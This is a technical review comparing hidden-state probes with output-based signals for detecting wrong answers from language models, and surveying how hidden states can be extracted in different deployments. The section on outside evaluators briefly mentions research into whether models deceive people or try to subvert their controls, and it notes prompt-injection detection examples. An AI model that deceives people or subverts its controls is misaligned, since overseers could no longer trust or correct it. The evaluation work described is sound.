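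The latest signal can also be the best one to use. Liang and colleagues give the example of an opinion question put to a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The token probabilities are spread over many phrasings, which looks like uncertainty, but all the answers take the same stance. On a maths question, the sampled answers agree with one another and are all wrong. The distribution over meanings therefore shows no uncertainty, although the hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

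The ordering ranks signals by the information they contain, but a probe may not be able to use all of it. A hidden state has thousands of numbers unrelated to the target, and a probe with limited training data has to find the few that matter. The ordering also applies only to signals from a single run of the model. Asking the model follow-up questions starts a new run, which is how some black-box methods have beaten white-box probes.

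Hidden states are useful because the model has already processed the text, and a simple regression can extract some of the results. In one sense, they add no information to the text, since the prompt and the answer determine every hidden state once the weights are fixed, and someone who knew the facts could judge the answer from the text alone. How much hidden states improve the estimate in practice has to be measured.

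### The last layer is a special case

For the last layer, one can work out exactly what the output gives away. Let n be the normalised last hidden state, with d numbers, and let W be the unembedding matrix, which has d columns. The logits are

z = Wn

If W has full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, then WᵀW has an inverse and

n = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz

A linear probe computes w·n + b. Substituting for n gives

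w·n = v·z, where v = W(WᵀW)⁻¹w

Every linear probe on the normalised last state n has a matching linear probe on the logits z that gives every answer the same score. The reverse also holds, because v·z = (Wᵀv)·n, where W is the matrix that maps n to z. For linear probes, someone who can see all the logits therefore gains nothing from also seeing n. Liang and colleagues note that researchers often assume W has full rank.

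Logprobs work almost as well as logits. Each logprob is the logit minus an offset that is the same for the whole vocabulary but differs between positions. This offset cancels if the entries of v sum to zero. Such a v exists as long as no combination of W's columns gives a vector of all ones.

For example, a three-token vocabulary could have unembedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the hidden state is n = (1.4, −0.2), the logits are 1.4, −0.2 and 1.2, and the logprobs are −0.70, −2.30 and −0.90. A probe with w = (2, 1) gives 2.6 on the hidden state. Weights of (1, 0, 1) on the logits or (−1, −2, 3) on the logprobs also give 2.6.

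In real models, rounding may matter because some directions of the hidden state affect the logits so little that small errors in the logits can hide them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 3,439 of the 3,584 directions account for 99% of the variance in the unembedding matrix, but the other 145 hold 22% of the hidden state's squared length. Liang and colleagues found that a probe on this weakly expressed part alone predicts correctness well, but that adding it to the rest hardly improves the prediction, so losing it would probably make little difference to the prediction.

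Twenty logprobs give at most twenty equations for the 4,096 numbers in the last hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves more than 4,000 dimensions undetermined. Twenty logits can exactly reproduce a linear probe on that state only if the probe's weights are a linear combination of those tokens' unembedding rows. If the twenty tokens are the most probable ones, they also change from one question to the next, so a fitted weight would not always apply to the same token. Even a complete set of logits does not recover the middle layers, where probes usually work best.

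A good score may not need the whole vector, though. On a yes-or-no question, the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" is u·n, where u is the difference between two unembedding rows. This margin is a linear probe whose weights come with the model. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared it with trained probes on 1,200 logic problems. In each problem, the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did, and a single change made the other half invalid.

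| AUROC for telling valid from invalid conclusions | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes–no margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The smallest model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, so its text carried no information about validity. Its margin was informative, and moving the threshold between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe beat the margin by 7.6 points of AUROC for this model, but by only about one point for the two larger ones.

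The probe's advantage over the margin returned on a harder kind of problem. Villuri and colleagues described an ant walking on a grid and asked the 0.6B model whether it ended at a given position. On short paths, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587. On longer paths, neither did much better than chance, presumably because the model had not computed the position. The margin can also fail badly when the answer labels are arbitrary. When "B" stood for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options, meaning it ranked nearly every pair backwards.

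### Measured gains from hidden states

Liang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the ordering. They used three models and 3,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, PopQA (questions about entities, many of them obscure) and the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU. For every question the model wrote its most probable answer and 20 sampled ones. They then trained probes to predict whether the most probable answer was wrong, adding features in four steps:

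1. eight numbers describing how the answers group into meanings, such as semantic entropy and the number of groups;
2. ten numbers from the token probabilities of the main answer;
3. the hidden state at the last answer token in layer 17, compressed to 128 numbers for the Qwen models and 512 for Llama;
4. summaries of attention and of the size of each layer's update.

| AUROC | Meanings | + token probabilities | + hidden state | + layer writes |
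|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TriviaQA** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| **PopQA** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
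| **MMLU** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

The probes in the third column use token probabilities and the results of 20 extra generations as well as hidden states, so the column measures what a hidden state adds once the sampling has been done. The experiment does not show how a hidden state alone would compare with the 20 samples, which someone trying to avoid the extra sampling would want to know.

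Hidden states added 2.4 points on TriviaQA and 3.6 on PopQA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the other two models, they never added more than 0.8. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how a model spreads information about correctness across the hidden state. But the Llama model is also instruction-tuned and shows hardly any gain, so tuning can't be the whole explanation. A few scores fall when features are added, which more information should never cause. This is another case of the usable-information problem, in which the probe makes worse predictions despite having more information available.

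Internal access helps most with confident errors. When Liang and colleagues kept only answers that the model had given high probabilities, errors became harder to predict at every level, but hidden states' lead over token probabilities grew on TriviaQA and PopQA. This makes sense, since a confidently wrong answer looks much like a confidently right one in the output. Eusebi and colleagues' trajectory probe, which reads layer writes, also gained most where the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated.

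On MMLU the extra features made almost no difference, because every answer is a single letter and sampling produces no variety of wording. EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states of sampled answers differ, fell to chance there because the states were almost identical. Access to hidden states doesn't help if the score measures a kind of variation that the task suppresses.

Gains on multiple choice are not always near zero. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found larger gains on cybersecurity questions. They built a strong baseline from everything outside the model: the prompt, the text and format of the answer, token probabilities, and agreement between samples. They then added the score of a probe on hidden states. Their other task asked for the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and they counted a response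 as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist.

| AUROC | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

On the identifier task, a classifier using only the identifier strings reached an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement. The same identifiers could appear in training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones are real. A probe with an AUROC of 0.944 therefore adds almost nothing, even though that score looks impressive on its own.

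Part of Llama's six-point gain on multiple choice arose because the baseline used only the option Llama had chosen. Llama's responses usually included an explanation too, and when Li, Ma and Wang put the full response into the baseline, the gain shrank to 3.9 points. That is still about ten times the largest gain on MMLU. The two studies used different datasets and probes. Liang and colleagues compressed the hidden state before using it, while Li, Ma and Wang gave all of it to a logistic regression. In Li, Ma and Wang's own data, replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network reduced Qwen's gain on multiple choice from 2.9 points to 0.5. Neither group ran the other's set-up, so it's hard to say which difference explains the disagreement.

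Whether hidden states do better than outputs can depend on the choice of output baseline. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions and subtracted the average hidden state of incorrect answers from that of correct ones. They used the resulting direction to choose answers in multiple-choice tests. Across 12 models and three knowledge tests, it did worse than the best method based on option-letter probabilities in all 36 combinations, by 3.4 to 26 points. It did better than a weaker baseline, the probability of each answer's text, in 34 of the 36.

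The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the direction beat the output for 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. But a direction computed from the answers without the questions recovered 96% of the original direction's accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage comes from whether the answer sounds true by itself, which the outputs of larger models also come to reflect.

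Two other comparisons suggest that simple features explain much of what probes achieve. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved accuracy in predicting correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt and its category, which is within the variation between test splits. Villuri and colleagues had a 4B model write out conclusions instead of judging them, and found that ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, outperformed probes by 12 to 13 points. The failed outputs were often fragments, which are visible without internal access.

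### Probes on unfamiliar data

In most of these experiments, the training and test questions came from the same dataset. A deployed probe will have to handle other kinds of questions, where its advantage often shrinks or disappears.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) starts with RAGTruth, a dataset in which models work from supplied documents and human annotators mark claims that the documents do not support. Across the dataset's three tasks, LLaMA-2 7B made unsupported claims in 86% of responses that turned structured data into text, 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. Flagging every data-to-text response and nothing else therefore gives an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses attention and feed-forward signals, scored 0.733 or 0.746 depending on the version.

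Hidden states make this shortcut easy to take. A linear probe on the last layer recognised the data-to-text prompts perfectly. Within a single task, where the shortcut is no use, logistic regression on hidden states scored between 0.64 and 0.69, compared with 0.795 on the three tasks together. Moving the detectors to SQuAD left little:

| AUROC, LLaMA-2 7B | Fitted and tested on RAGTruth | Fitted on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
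|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |

Some of the fall from 0.795 to 0.514 occurred because the initial score was inflated, but 0.514 is still close to chance.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven datasets and compared their weights to find out why probes often fail to transfer between tasks. Probes for general trivia and factual questions worked fairly well on one another's data, but probes for biology or arithmetic did not transfer to other subjects. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had a similarity above 0.7. When a penalty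 forced most weights to zero, the probes for most pairs of tasks also relied on largely different coordinates of the hidden state.

"Orthogonal" is a bit strong. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while orthogonal vectors are at 90, and the similarity of two probes explained only about a third of the variation in how well they transferred. Different weights can also produce similar scores when the numbers in a hidden state are correlated. The tests on mixed data are more convincing. Performance still dropped substantially when a probe was trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh. Even the best combination of the six other probes, chosen using labels from the seventh task, did worse than that task's own probe. But a probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the specialised ones, so a single probe can cover several kinds of questions if the training data include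 them.

Other results on transfer are mixed. Armstrong and colleagues found that directions from different knowledge tests are similar, while the TruthfulQA direction is nearly at right angles to them. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), neither a new type of probe nor an ordinary linear one transferred reliably when trained on two question-answering datasets and tested on a third. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports average AUROCs of about 0.88 on the HaluBench dataset for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and one other probe. Most other internal-state methods were near chance, every method failed on a set of legal texts, and transfer between datasets was poor.

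*Grounding Probes* (2026) is the clearest counterexample. It uses RAGTruth to train probes that predict from an observer model's hidden states whether a response fits the supplied documents. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a different dataset, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943. They did less well on dialogue and summaries. The probes may have succeeded because checking a response against a text in the prompt could depend less on the subject than recalling a fact does, but this is a guess, and the weaker result on summaries counts against it.

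In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of features on seven datasets, changing one design choice at a time to see which ones make a probe transfer. Raw hidden states and attention features were hardest to beat when training and test data matched, and larger networks added little to them. These features' lead narrowed considerably on new datasets, and most of all on new types of task. Larger networks generally made transfer worse, probably because they learned more patterns specific to the training data.

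The features whose performance dropped less on unfamiliar questions were more compressed. One measures how much internal signals vary, so it needs white-box access. Another is the ten largest token probabilities, which grey-box access can provide. Tests on data similar to the training data therefore overstate how much a user who expects unfamiliar questions loses without access to hidden states.

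Srey and colleagues then tested probes trained on the seven datasets on single claims from longer texts about subjects such as people, films and cities. For Qwen-3-8B, the probes on compressed features were among the best methods on average. For Gemma and Llama models, methods that need no training were often as good as the probes or better, and some probes were close to chance in some subject areas. The obvious remedy is to train the probe on labelled claims from the new domain, and it may not need many. On the original datasets, Qwen-3-8B probes reached useful accuracy with 128 to 256 labelled answers and improved only modestly with more.

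## Deployments in which hidden states can be read

A few hundred labelled answers can be enough to train a probe, so getting the hidden states is often the harder part. A machine running a model computes them for each token and normally overwrites them moments later. Whether anyone can save them depends on who controls the machine and what software it runs.

### Research code on local weights

Researchers usually run an open model on their own machine, using Hugging Face's Python library Transformers. Setting `output_hidden_states=True` makes the model return its hidden states along with its logits. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, returns 37 arrays, one for the embedding and one for each layer. Each array has a row of 4,096 numbers for every token.

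In Llama and Qwen models, the last array of hidden states differs from the others because the Transformers library returns it after the final normalisation. During generation, the library returns the arrays step by step. The first step covers the whole prompt, and each later step covers one new token. The last sampled token never goes back into the model, so it has no hidden state. This hardly matters if that token is the marker that ends the answer, but if the answer stopped at a length limit, getting the hidden state of its last token requires running the model again.

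The Transformers library can also return attention maps, but only with its slower attention code. To read anything else, such as the feed-forward writes that the trajectory probe uses, researchers attach a *hook*, a small Python function that copies the output of a chosen part of the model each time that part runs.

### How much there is to store

Research code can save every hidden state, but the files soon get very large. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, works out the size for a text of about 8,000 tokens, saving four layers of Qwen3-8B at two bytes per number. With exactly 8,192 tokens, the sum is

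8,192 tokens × 4 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 268,435,456 bytes ≈ 268 MB

The text itself takes up something like 35 KB. A probe that reads only the last token at one layer needs 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or 8 KB. The same arithmetic gives the other sizes for this text and model:

| What one saves | Size |
|---|---|
| Hidden state, last token, one layer | 8 KB |
| Hidden states, last token, embedding and all layers | 303 KB |
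| Hidden states, all tokens, one layer | 67 MB |
| Hidden states, all tokens, four layers | 268 MB |
| Hidden states, all tokens, embedding and all layers | 2.5 GB |
| Attention map of one head | 134 MB |
| Attention maps of all 1,152 heads | 155 GB |

Ten thousand texts of this length would fill 2.7 TB at four layers, but only 82 MB with one vector each.

An attention map has an entry for every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the size of the map but only doubles the size of the hidden states. No token attends to later ones, so almost half the map's entries are zero and could be left out. Some attention methods don't need the full maps. RAUQ, for example, uses only each token's weight on the token before it, which takes about 6 MB for all the heads in the middle third of Qwen3-8B.

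*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) trains probes to predict whether a program written by a model is correct, and leaves out attention weights because of their size. In this setting, probes that read a single token's hidden state, the 8 KB option, did best, with an AUROC of up to 0.90 on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. Following the hidden states over many tokens gave no consistent improvement.

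### Self-hosted serving engines

A company that serves an open model to many users normally runs it on an inference engine, software built to answer many requests at once at low cost. vLLM, a popular open-source engine, had no built-in system for saving hidden states before version 0.18. People who needed them either used the Transformers library, which is much slower for large models, or patched vLLM's internals. The patches often required turning off features such as automatic batching, and they needed updating as vLLM changed.

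One obstacle was size, because 268 MB is too much to return in the reply to a single request. Even holding the hidden-state vectors briefly on the GPU is awkward, because vLLM reserves GPU memory in advance and shares it among all the requests in progress. It may also split a long prompt into chunks or suspend one request to make room for another, and any saved vectors have to stay matched to the right request. Schmitt-Ulms also wanted to avoid adding work to every request, since most deployments never need hidden states.

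Fast engines can also prevent hooks from running. They can record the sequence of GPU operations as a *CUDA graph* and replay it without returning to Python at each step. A hook is a Python function, so it doesn't run during the replay. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *vLLM Hook v1* that ordinary hooks work only in "eager" mode, in which Python launches each operation separately.

vLLM added support for saving hidden states because of demand from *speculative decoding*, not from uncertainty methods. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in parallel, which can make generation two to five times faster. Some draft models, such as those of the EAGLE-3 method, predict tokens better because they take the large model's hidden states as input. Training such a draft model requires a large collection of those states.

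Running such a draft model also requires them, so vLLM already had code for passing hidden states from the large model to the small one. The extraction system reuses that code:

1. The user lists the layers to save. vLLM sets up a dummy draft model and passes it the hidden states from those layers.
2. The dummy model has its own *key-value cache*, the store in which an engine normally keeps each token's attention keys and values to avoid recomputing them. It writes the hidden states into this cache and computes nothing.
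3. A connector, a component made for moving cache contents elsewhere, writes the hidden states to disk, with one file per request.

The cache can handle hidden states because each one, like a key or a value, belongs to one token and is valid only if the preceding tokens are the same. The reply contains the path of a file that holds the token numbers and an array of hidden states indexed by token and layer.

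vLLM's current documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, lists several limits. Extraction is incompatible with chunked prompts, so users must switch chunking off, although Schmitt-Ulms expected the design to work with them. By default, vLLM saves only the states of the prompt tokens. Setting `include_output_tokens` adds those of the generated tokens, but the instructions for version 0.22 don't include this option. Users can save the last layer's output, but vLLM stores it before the final normalisation. A last-layer probe trained on arrays from Transformers would therefore get the wrong input unless the user first applied the final normalisation to vLLM's output.

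Extraction also slows the engine. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* measured a 20.4% drop in the speed at which vLLM processed prompts one at a time, using Qwen3-4B on one A100 GPU and excluding the time to write files. The figure comes from the developers of a competing tool, DMI, which had an overhead of 14.0% in the same test. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, vLLM saved all 37 states per token in this comparison, so a probe that needs only one layer should slow the engine less.

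### vLLM Hook

vLLM Hook is a plug-in for vLLM that began at IBM Research. Version 1 dates from November 2026. A configuration file tells it which layers and token positions to capture, and by default it builds the copying step into the CUDA graph, so the engine can keep replaying the graph. Ko and colleagues describe the slowdown during generation as small.

They also write that vLLM itself gives no access to activations. For hidden states, that has been out of date since version 0.18. The plug-in still does several things that vLLM's own system does not:

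| | vLLM's own extraction | vLLM Hook, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | hidden states | hidden states, attention queries and keys |
| Token positions | all prompt tokens, with output tokens as an option | set in the configuration file |
| Returns | path of a file on the server | data in memory with the answer, or a file |
| Can change hidden states during generation | no | yes |
| Example probes included | no | yes |

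Queries and keys matter for methods such as RAUQ and ICR Probe. Fast attention code computes attention weights in small pieces, so, as ProjectDMX points out, there is no full map to save. vLLM Hook instead saves the queries and keys and recomputes the weights of selected heads afterwards. Its examples use these weights to detect prompt injection, in which outside text is meant to override the model's instructions. The weights could also be used for RAUQ, though none of the examples do this.

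Two of the examples are hallucination probes. One labels answers about scientific claims as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. The other reads the hidden state of the last prompt token at one layer and estimates the probability of hallucination before the model writes anything.

The choice of token positions matters a good deal for a last-token probe. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the project's code page, reports the developers' own tests comparing the plug-in's earlier version with vLLM's own extraction. Capturing only the last token took much less time, and the time did not grow with prompt length. When the plug-in captured all tokens, its numbers matched vLLM's, and it did not need a dummy draft model, which takes up cache memory.

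Neither tool chooses the layer or trains the probe. Ko and colleagues expect users to do both beforehand, outside vLLM. Transformers is the obvious place to do this, but Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between its hidden states and vLLM's can cause bugs. It is safer to fit the final probe on states saved by the engine that will run it.

### Re-reading text from a rented model

Many people use open models through a hosting company that returns only text. Installing vLLM's hidden-state extraction system would not by itself help the host's customers, because the reply contains a path on the server's disk, which they can't open. The option that lets clients choose the path is off by default because it would allow them to write files anywhere on the server.

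The customer has another way to get the hidden states, because the weights are public. *Re-reading* means running the finished text through one's own copy of the model:

1. Join the prompt and the answer into one sequence of tokens, exactly as the host's model received and produced them.
2. Run the copy over the whole sequence once, without generating anything.
3. Save the hidden states at the layer and token the probe needs.

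These are the same hidden states that the host computed, apart from rounding. In a model that generates text from left to right, the state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Random sampling affects the states only through the tokens it selects, and the transcript records those tokens.

vLLM's first version of extraction relied on this procedure. It saved prompt tokens only, so Schmitt-Ulms recommended limiting the output to one token. To get the states for an answer, a user can send the whole finished conversation as the prompt and discard the extra token. A company can therefore serve its users on an unmodified engine and re-read the logs on another machine later.

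An exact match requires the copy to process the same tokens with the same weights:

- **Weights.** The host may have fine-tuned the model or updated it without changing its name.
- **Precision.** Hosts often store weights in 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which changes every hidden state slightly.
- **Chat template.** Each model has a format for turning a conversation into tokens, with special markers around each message. A missing marker changes the states after it.
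- **System prompt.** The host may put its own instructions, or today's date, in front of the user's message.
- **Tokens.** The same text can be cut into tokens in more than one way. The model may have written a word as two tokens that the tokenizer would encode as one, so token numbers from the host are better than text.

Text missing from the start of the transcript affects the hidden states of everything after it. Suppose an attention head weights all the tokens it can reach equally and adds the average of their values to the stream. If the user's two tokens have values 1 and 3, the head adds 2 at the second token. If the host had put another token with value 8 in front, the head would have added 4. Reasoning text that the host removes from its replies affects the hidden states of the final answer in the same way.

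If re-reading gives h + e instead of h, the weighted sum of a linear probe with weights w changes by w·e. Rounding errors point in many directions and may largely cancel. An omitted system prompt is more likely to shift the sum in the same direction for every answer. A constant shift does not change the AUROC but moves answers across any fixed threshold. In practice, the shift will also vary between answers, which lowers the AUROC too.

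If the host returns logprobs, the customer can check its copy of the model against the host's by computing the logprobs of the same tokens. For example, if the host returns −0.41 for a token, a value of −0.42 from the copy would suggest a match, while −1.90 would point to a difference in the weights or the preceding text. Close agreement doesn't prove that the hidden states match, since different hidden states can give similar probabilities, but the check should catch most mistakes in the template or system prompt.

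When the customer's copy can't exactly match the host's model, the customer can train the probe on the hidden states the copy produces when it re-reads the host's answers. The probe then learns from vectors with the same kind of small errors as those it will read later. If the mismatch is large enough, the copy is effectively an observer model.

Re-reading requires a machine that can hold the model, which the customer may have rented a host to avoid. It takes less computing time than generating the answer, because the copy processes all the tokens in parallel. The copy can also stop at the probe's layer, so a probe on layer 18 of gpt-oss-120b needs only the embedding table and the first 18 of the 36 layers, about half the weights. Re-reading happens after the host has generated the answer, so it can't prevent a bad answer from being generated, but it can keep a doubtful one from reaching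 the user if the application waits for the score.

### Remote services that run the user's code

Some research services solve the hardware problem by keeping a large open model loaded, sharing it among many users and letting them send code along with a prompt. A user's code might take the state after layer 18 at the last token, multiply it by weights the user supplies and return the sum. The service inserts those operations into the model's computation and returns one number, so the 268 MB of hidden states doesn't have to cross the network.

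A service that lets users read hidden states remotely gives someone who can't run a model themselves nearly the same access as someone who can, but only for the models the service has loaded. These are generally open models, because the service needs the weights.

Other services offer a fixed set of tools. In late 2024, Goodfire, an interpretability company, introduced Ember as the first hosted API of this kind, with support for Llama 3.3 70B. Ember uses *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number stands for something recognisable. If a service returns only those numbers, users have to train new probes on them, because existing probes for hidden states would not work.

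### Providers of closed models

A company that runs its own closed model can read everything a researcher can read in an open one. Google DeepMind, for example, does this in its products with probes that detect misuse of Gemini.

Ko and colleagues contrast probes of this kind with the more common design, in which a second model inspects the first one's input and output. A provider that uses a probe doesn't need to run a second model. The difficulty is getting the inference engine to output the hidden-state vector without slowing down. A provider that wrote its own engine can change it as needed.

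Customers of a closed model can't run the transcript back through the same model to read its hidden states, because they don't have the weights. The provider could choose to run an uncertainty probe and return the score, which would take up a few bytes.

### Evaluators inside a provider

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators more access to their internal systems. The evaluators mostly study whether models deceive people or work against their developers, rather than whether individual answers are wrong. But probes for either purpose need the same hidden states, so the terms of this access show how much of a closed model outsiders can examine.

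Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team has six members. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly on par with those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. This description doesn't specify whether their access includes activations. If Anthropic's risk teams can run probes on its models, METR's team presumably can too.

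OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for several of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Access described | Are model internals mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | researchers who will "analyze model internals" | yes |
| METR | samples from checkpoints of one large training run, transcripts, monitoring records | no |
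| Apollo Research | selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems, tools and compute for its own tests | no |
| Transluce | a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, transcripts, selected evaluations, safety documents | no |

Goodfire's access must include activations or something computed from them, since the only other internals to analyse are the weights. Its findings will mainly go to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

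Whether METR and Apollo Research can read hidden states depends largely on how they use the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Anyone who can run a checkpoint with their own code can read its hidden states, but sampling from it may only mean sending prompts and getting text back. METR's terms refer to sampling. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". One of its research questions is whether the reasoning behind a model's attempts to subvert its controls would be detectable. Both hidden states and written chains of thought could help answer that.

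In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), outside researchers said the access was too narrow. They mainly objected to restrictions on conversations with employees and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. Broader access to employees and messages would not by itself let an assessor run a probe.

Evaluators who read activations may not be able to publish the details. Anthropic can require METR to remove information about its models' architectures, and a full description of a probe includes the layer it reads and the length of the activation vectors. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

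Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most specific terms of access. It says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can request more during the six-week pilot, which starts in early December 2026, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so a refused request for activations would become public.

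## What commercial APIs return and why a probe cannot run on it

Most users of a closed model access it through an API that returns only what the provider chooses to include, which is mainly text. Some models also return logprobs, but providers have added and removed these often enough that a description from 2025 may well be wrong by now.

### What the APIs return

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Reasoning" here means text that a model writes for itself before it answers.

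| Models | Answer text | Logprobs with reasoning on | Logprobs with reasoning off | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | yes | no | no setting turns reasoning off | summary on request |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | yes | no | yes, probably up to 20 per position | summary on request |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | yes | no | no | summary on request |
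| Google: Gemini 3 series | yes | no | no | summary on request |

The OpenAI rows come mostly from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove the logprob parameters from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so their users have black-box access. GPT-6.1 Terra users have grey-box access when they set a request's effort to "none", but black-box access when they leave it at the default, "medium".

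The limit of 20 is less certain for the newest models. *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, a page in the documentation for OpenAI's Java library, describes logprobs for the 20 most likely tokens. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer confirms that a request for 20 works on GPT-4.1 nano, an older, non-reasoning model.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* is a guide to running code written for OpenAI's API on Claude. Anthropic ignores requests for logprobs without raising an error and returns a logprobs field that is always empty, so a program that averages an answer's logprobs may fail at a later step than the one that caused the problem. Anthropic points developers to its own software for other features missing from this compatibility layer, such as prompt caching, but offers no such alternative for logprobs, which suggests that Claude's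 native API doesn't return them either.

Google's policy has changed the most. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and declared that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". That overstated what a few probabilities per token reveal. Developers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 had suddenly begun to return an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on the same forum whether this was a bug and was told that 3.X models intentionally no longer return logprobs.

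Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, and on older models they conflict. J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs, but a developer in the other thread had seen them stop working on 2.5 too. Where Google offers logprobs, developers can request 1 to 20 candidates per position, according to the reference pages of LangChain, a third-party library.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withhold their models' raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* (the GPT-5.5 edition) and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe summaries that customers can request. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning, and current models omit even the summary by default. A different model writes that summary, so a customer who searches it for signs of doubt is reading another model's account of what Claude wrote. On several recent models, asking Claude to put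 its reasoning in the answer instead may lead to a refusal.

### Where the probe fails

Suppose a developer wants to use a probe that reads the hidden state at layer 18 and the last token of the answer. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models includes a sample response to the question "What is the capital of France?", with these contents:

| Part of the response | Content | What the probe could take from it |
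|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: summary | a short paragraph about giving a brief answer | nothing; it is text |
| Message: text | "The capital of France is Paris." | the words, without the vectors computed at them |
| Message: logprobs | an empty list | nothing |
| Message: annotations | an empty list | nothing |
| Message: status | "completed" | nothing |

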